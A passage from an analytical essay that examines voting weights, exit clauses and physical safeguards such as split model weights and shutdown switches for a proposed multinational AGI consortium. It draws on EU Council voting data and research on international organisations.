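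Von Ondarza treats a government as outvoted whenever it abstains or votes no. By that measure Hungary lost 14 times, Slovakia nine and Germany seven. France lost twice, after only three defeats in the previous fifteen years by his count (his earlier work with Stürzer counts five). Cyprus, Ireland, Lithuania and Luxembourg, all small members, never lost.

Voting power does not explain this pattern. If every government voted yes or no at random, Germany would be on the winning side about 60% of the time and a state as small as Luxembourg about 52%. Germany was actually on the winning side in 93% of the votes and Luxembourg in all of them. Von Ondarza attributes the four small states' record to skilful negotiation. They may also see little point in voting no when it cannot change the result.

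The figures have a large gap and apparently omit the January 2026 vote on the Mercosur agreement. Ireland opposed the agreement, according to press reports, yet it is listed among the states that never lost. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues explain in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that the Council must publish its votes on legislation but keeps most others private, including those on sanctions. The published votes also cover only the final compromise, so the data contain no rejections because governments abandon proposals that lack support before that stage.

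### Does consensus make the weights unimportant?

Decisions by consensus have become common well beyond the EU. In *What Consensus?*, Gould (2016) coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. If members nearly always agree in the end, a dispute over a few percentage points of voting weight may seem pointless.

The opposing view is that governments bargain with the vote in mind. A minister who can complete a blocking minority will ask for a larger concession than one who knows that the others can reach the quota without her. Von Ondarza and Stürzer conclude that majority voting in the Council serves mainly to push governments towards compromise. They found no vote in which Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all lost, and infer that talks continue when all four object. The Commission's concessions before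 the Mercosur vote, when Italy's support could change the result, also fit this view.

Hungary's record is more telling because it can block an EU decision alone when the rule is unanimity but can be outvoted when a qualified majority is enough. Governments have used 48 vetoes since 2011, 21 of them Hungarian, according to figures from the political scientist Michal Ovádek in Africanews' *Is the EU’s own veto right a leverage tool?* (2026). Comparing Hungary's record under the two rules is imperfect, since unanimity covers the most divisive subjects, such as foreign policy.

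The online bargaining experiment described earlier suggests the same conclusion, but its participants could neither change the rules nor leave and get what they wanted elsewhere.

Governments can sometimes avoid a voting rule by using a different procedure. EU members used to renew their freeze of Russian assets every six months by unanimous decision, so any one of them could end it at the next renewal. IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* describes how they then froze the assets indefinitely under Article 122 of the EU treaty, which allows decisions by qualified majority. Voting weights therefore matter most when every member needs the common decision and no other procedure can produce it. A leading state with its own AI laboratories would need the common decision less than other members.

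### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

States choose a voting rule before they know which votes they will lose. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that all the major systems are unsatisfactory. They trace this to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that permits efficient decisions and also protects each member's legitimate interests, rather than to great-power politics. Forethought quotes their description of the trade-off, in which a higher quota makes decisions harder to reach but reduces the harm to outvoted members.

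Nine members with one vote each illustrate both costs, if every division of the members is equally likely:

| Votes needed | Share of divisions in which a proposal passes | Share in which a given member objects and loses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 25.4% | 7.2% |
| 7 | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0% |

The first increases in the quota add a lot of protection, but the last one removes only a one-in-512 risk and cuts the number of winning coalitions from ten to one.

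Unequal votes make some members more likely to be outvoted than others. Under the 52% rule, the other members can never outvote the United States. If only the founders vote under that rule, each of the other founders objects and loses in 25% of divisions on routine matters and 5.7% on major ones. Under the EU's double majority with a floor of four, the United States would lose in 7.2% of divisions. With square-root weights and the calculated quota, it would lose in 0.4%.

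The stakes of each lost vote matter as well as how often a state loses. A government might accept losing one budget vote in ten but refuse to join a body that could, even once, deploy a model the government considered dangerous. Quadratic voting would account for such differences, and Posner and Sykes favour it in theory, although they concede that it may be too new or unusual to adopt soon.

The political scientists Blake and Payton, whose work Forethought uses to classify voting rules, collected the rules that states chose when founding 266 organisations between 1944 and 2005. They sorted them into unanimity, equal votes with a majority, and weighted votes. They argue that no rule provides all four things a founder wants: control over decisions, the membership of the states that matter, compliance, and the ability to respond when circumstances change.

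They then estimated how an organisation's features changed the probability of each rule:

| Feature | Rule it favours | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted votes | +76 percentage points |
| Regulates a commodity | Weighted votes | +30 |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted votes | +8 |
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | +48 |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity | +36 |

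The probability of unanimity also fell as the number of founders rose. With none of these features, it was around 50% with about five founders, about 25% with 15, and nearly zero with more than 40.

An AGI consortium would resemble both a fund and a security organisation. It would pool large sums and depend on one member's participation, which favours weighted votes. It would also affect its members' military position, and states usually insist on a veto where security is at stake. The 52% rule gives the United States both a large voting weight and a veto, but gives no other founder either one. The other founders might therefore object more strongly than the experience of development banks suggests.

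The estimates describe correlations, and the data cover only the rule for ordinary decisions at founding. They cannot establish whether a major power would have stayed out if the others had refused it extra votes, but they do show that a demand for such votes would not be unusual.

### The leading state's alternative

A state gains from joining if membership is worth more to it than its best alternative, even after counting the votes it would lose. For the United States, that alternative is a national project run by the government or private companies. Americans would make every decision in such a project, so the consortium has to offer something that an American project could not get alone.

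Forethought lists several benefits of joining for the leading state. Allies would share the cost, and their researchers might be unwilling to help build AGI for a country that would end up wholly dominant. Members that supply chips could promise the project priority access to advanced chips, help expand production and refuse to supply countries that broke the project's rules. Some American researchers might also prefer an international project to a purely governmental one.

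The United States has previously shared a technology in which it led. It had the money and technology to build a satellite system alone, and Hadshar finds that its allies put no substantial pressure on it to create Intelsat. It did so because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory. Hadshar argues that the United States depends on allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. But such motives can fade. The end of the Cold War was one reason Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

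Allies could make a national project less attractive, as well as making the joint one more attractive. They could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, close their markets to American AI products, or start their own programme. Forethought also mentions threats to supply China, and even cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. It concedes that many of these seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared that another country's success would leave them powerless. It adds that modest demands need less severe threats, and the 52% rule requires little of Washington.

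Some of these threats would also hurt the countries that carried them out. A country that supplied China to punish the United States could damage its own security, and one that closed its market would lose access to the products. An embargo on equipment would take time to work, because it would limit the production of new chips but leave existing ones running. If the United States expected to finish AGI within a year or two, the embargo, which is the suppliers' strongest threat, might take effect too late. The suppliers have the most bargaining power while the project still needs several more generations of chips.

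American leaders' beliefs about AI matter in a similar way. If they expected AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, Forethought thinks they would care mostly about sharing costs. If they expected an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, they would give up much more for security of supply, and allies would be more willing to carry out extreme threats. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to hold the first view. Expecting an intelligence explosion could also make a project less likely, since a government that expected AI to bring a decisive advantage would have more reason to keep it for itself.

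### The smaller members' alternative

If New Zealand or the Netherlands stayed out of the consortium, it would be excluded from decisions about AGI and perhaps from its benefits. Forethought thinks that, at worst, such states would risk losing all power over their future. They may therefore accept a very small share of the vote, because a minor influence on a few decisions is better than none.

Their consent to a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is fair. They could also lose more than the money they invest. Forethought's draft treaty would forbid members to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations outside the project unless the project approved. A country that stopped building its own capacity would have a worse alternative to membership five years later than on the day it signed.

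Allies can get better terms by first strengthening their alternative to a deal with the United States. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies agree among themselves before negotiating with Washington. A partnership of "bridge powers", like the one Abecassis and colleagues propose, would go further because it could continue if the talks failed. If eight states agreed on minimum terms first, they could jointly withhold chips, money and market access, rather than negotiate separately and risk losing their places to one another.

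### Leaving after a lost vote

Weaker states have often secured a right to leave in return for accepting unequal votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, report how often founding treaties contain an exit clause:

| Voting rule | Treaties with an exit clause |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 41% |
| One state, one vote, by majority | 57% |
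| Weighted votes | 77% |

The pattern suggests that vetoes and exit clauses substitute for each other, since a member that cannot block a harmful decision can escape its consequences by leaving. When governments were designing the IMF, an adviser to the US State Department argued that large members would use their votes with more restraint because small ones could withdraw. Daßler and colleagues also ran a regression on organisations created between 1945 and 2014, and again found that exit clauses were more common where decisions did not need unanimity.

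An exit clause would protect some members of an AGI consortium more than others. If the Netherlands left, the project could lose a critical supplier of equipment, so the other members would have a reason to listen to it. New Zealand's departure would barely affect the project. The United States, which already has the most votes in Forethought's proposal, would have the strongest threat to leave, so an exit clause written to reassure weaker members could add to its power.

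Daßler and colleagues find that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely in general, but say that declining powers increasingly use vetoes and threats of exit to extract concessions. They suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave. In an AGI consortium, a departing state might forfeit its equity and its rights to the models. This penalty would be effective only if the remaining members could prevent the departing state from obtaining the models.

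Forethought's draft treaty has no exit clause. Its main sanction is to bar countries outside the project and not in good standing from AI-related trade. This would be severe for a small state, but imposing it on the United States would also hurt the states doing so, because they would cut themselves off from the largest AI industry.

The United Kingdom is the clearest case of a large member that was often outvoted and then left. Von Ondarza and Stürzer count 167 votes that it lost, or 16% of the public votes held while it was a member. On institutional questions, it lost 46% of them. EUmatrix finds that British dissent grew in the years before the 2016 referendum. Hostility to the EU at home could explain both the lost votes and the departure, so the first did not necessarily cause the second. But a state that objects to how the institutions work, as well as to particular laws, may be closer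 to leaving than its overall voting record suggests.

No outside authority could force a major power to comply. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022) assumes this in its model, where countries of very different strength can use only *self-enforcing* rules, which each member finds it worthwhile to follow. A state will accept being outvoted if it would lose less by obeying than by giving up future cooperation.

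Suppose that membership is worth 1 unit a year more to the United States than acting alone, and that defying a decision would end the consortium. With ten years of cooperation ahead, the United States would accept a decision that left it up to 10 units worse off, but with one year left, it would accept a loss of only 1. As the project neared AGI, its leading member might need less future help and could gain more from ignoring a vote. Compliance with early budget votes would therefore be poor evidence that the United States would comply with a vote on the final deployment.

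### Who controls the computers

A vote to delay deployment binds the United States only if it cannot deploy the model anyway using computers on its own soil. If four founders withheld approval from a model under the 52% rule, the United States would have to wait, persuade them or break the treaty.

In 2011, a veto in NATO did not stop the states that could act alone from bombing Libya. Blake and Payton recount that Turkey blocked the alliance's operational planning because France wanted to keep political control of the campaign outside NATO. A coalition led by France, Britain and the United States had already started bombing.

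Forethought proposes three physical safeguards against an American seizure of the project. It would place data centres in other founding countries, divide each model's encrypted parameters, or *weights*, among the founders, and give the leaders of all the founders access to switches that shut the data centres down. The draft treaty includes only the rule on where data centres are located.

Placing half of the project's data centres outside the United States would ensure that the other founders kept some capacity if it broke away. But the United States would still have the other half, plus whatever its companies owned outside the project. These allies have far less AI computing capacity than the United States, so they would have to build a great deal to host half of a leading project. Forethought notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and its supply easier to expand.

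Forethought says that every founder's leadership would have access to the shut-down switches, but not whether one founder could use a switch alone. If it could, New Zealand could stop the project's work at any time, even if a double majority had approved it. If six founders had to agree, four could keep a data centre running in breach of a decision. A threshold of four for shutting down would match the number of founders that can refuse a deployment.

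A government that physically holds a data centre might also disconnect the switch or replace the equipment that the switch controls. Supporters can reply that the switch would still be useful if disabling it took weeks and the other founders could see it happening, because they would have time to stop chip deliveries, shut down their own sites and negotiate. This reply holds only if the other founders detect the tampering early and the government has too few machines already in place to finish developing AGI.

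Dividing the weights would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre needs the weights in a usable form to run the model. Anyone allowed to run it would therefore also have an opportunity to copy it. The United States could instead train a new model, since the likely contractors that Forethought names (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) have their main operations there or belong to an American company. In that case, dividing the weights would delay a breakaway by roughly the time needed for retraining.

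Sharing the parts among nine founding governments gives spies more targets, and Forethought accepts that involving more actors could make information security harder. But if unlocking a model takes six parts, a thief who stole five still couldn't use it. Four of the governments could also block access when the project urgently needed the model, for instance to study a fault in it.

A broader objection is that bureaucracy would put a multinational project at a disadvantage compared with an American one. Forethought acknowledges that slow or poor decisions could let competitors catch up or even lead to a loss of control over the AI. It answers that the United States would make most decisions alone. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a big enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought is willing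 to accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for that ability to slow down.

This answer works only if the project gains a lead. Larger training runs would not create one if a rival expanded just as quickly, and a pause of several months would then look risky to the state most afraid of losing. The physical safeguards would also affect routine work that the United States is supposed to manage quickly. If six founders had to unlock a model each time a data centre loaded it, daily operation would depend on their cooperation. Unlocking it once for general use would let the project run faster, but a government that seized the data centre could then take a working model.
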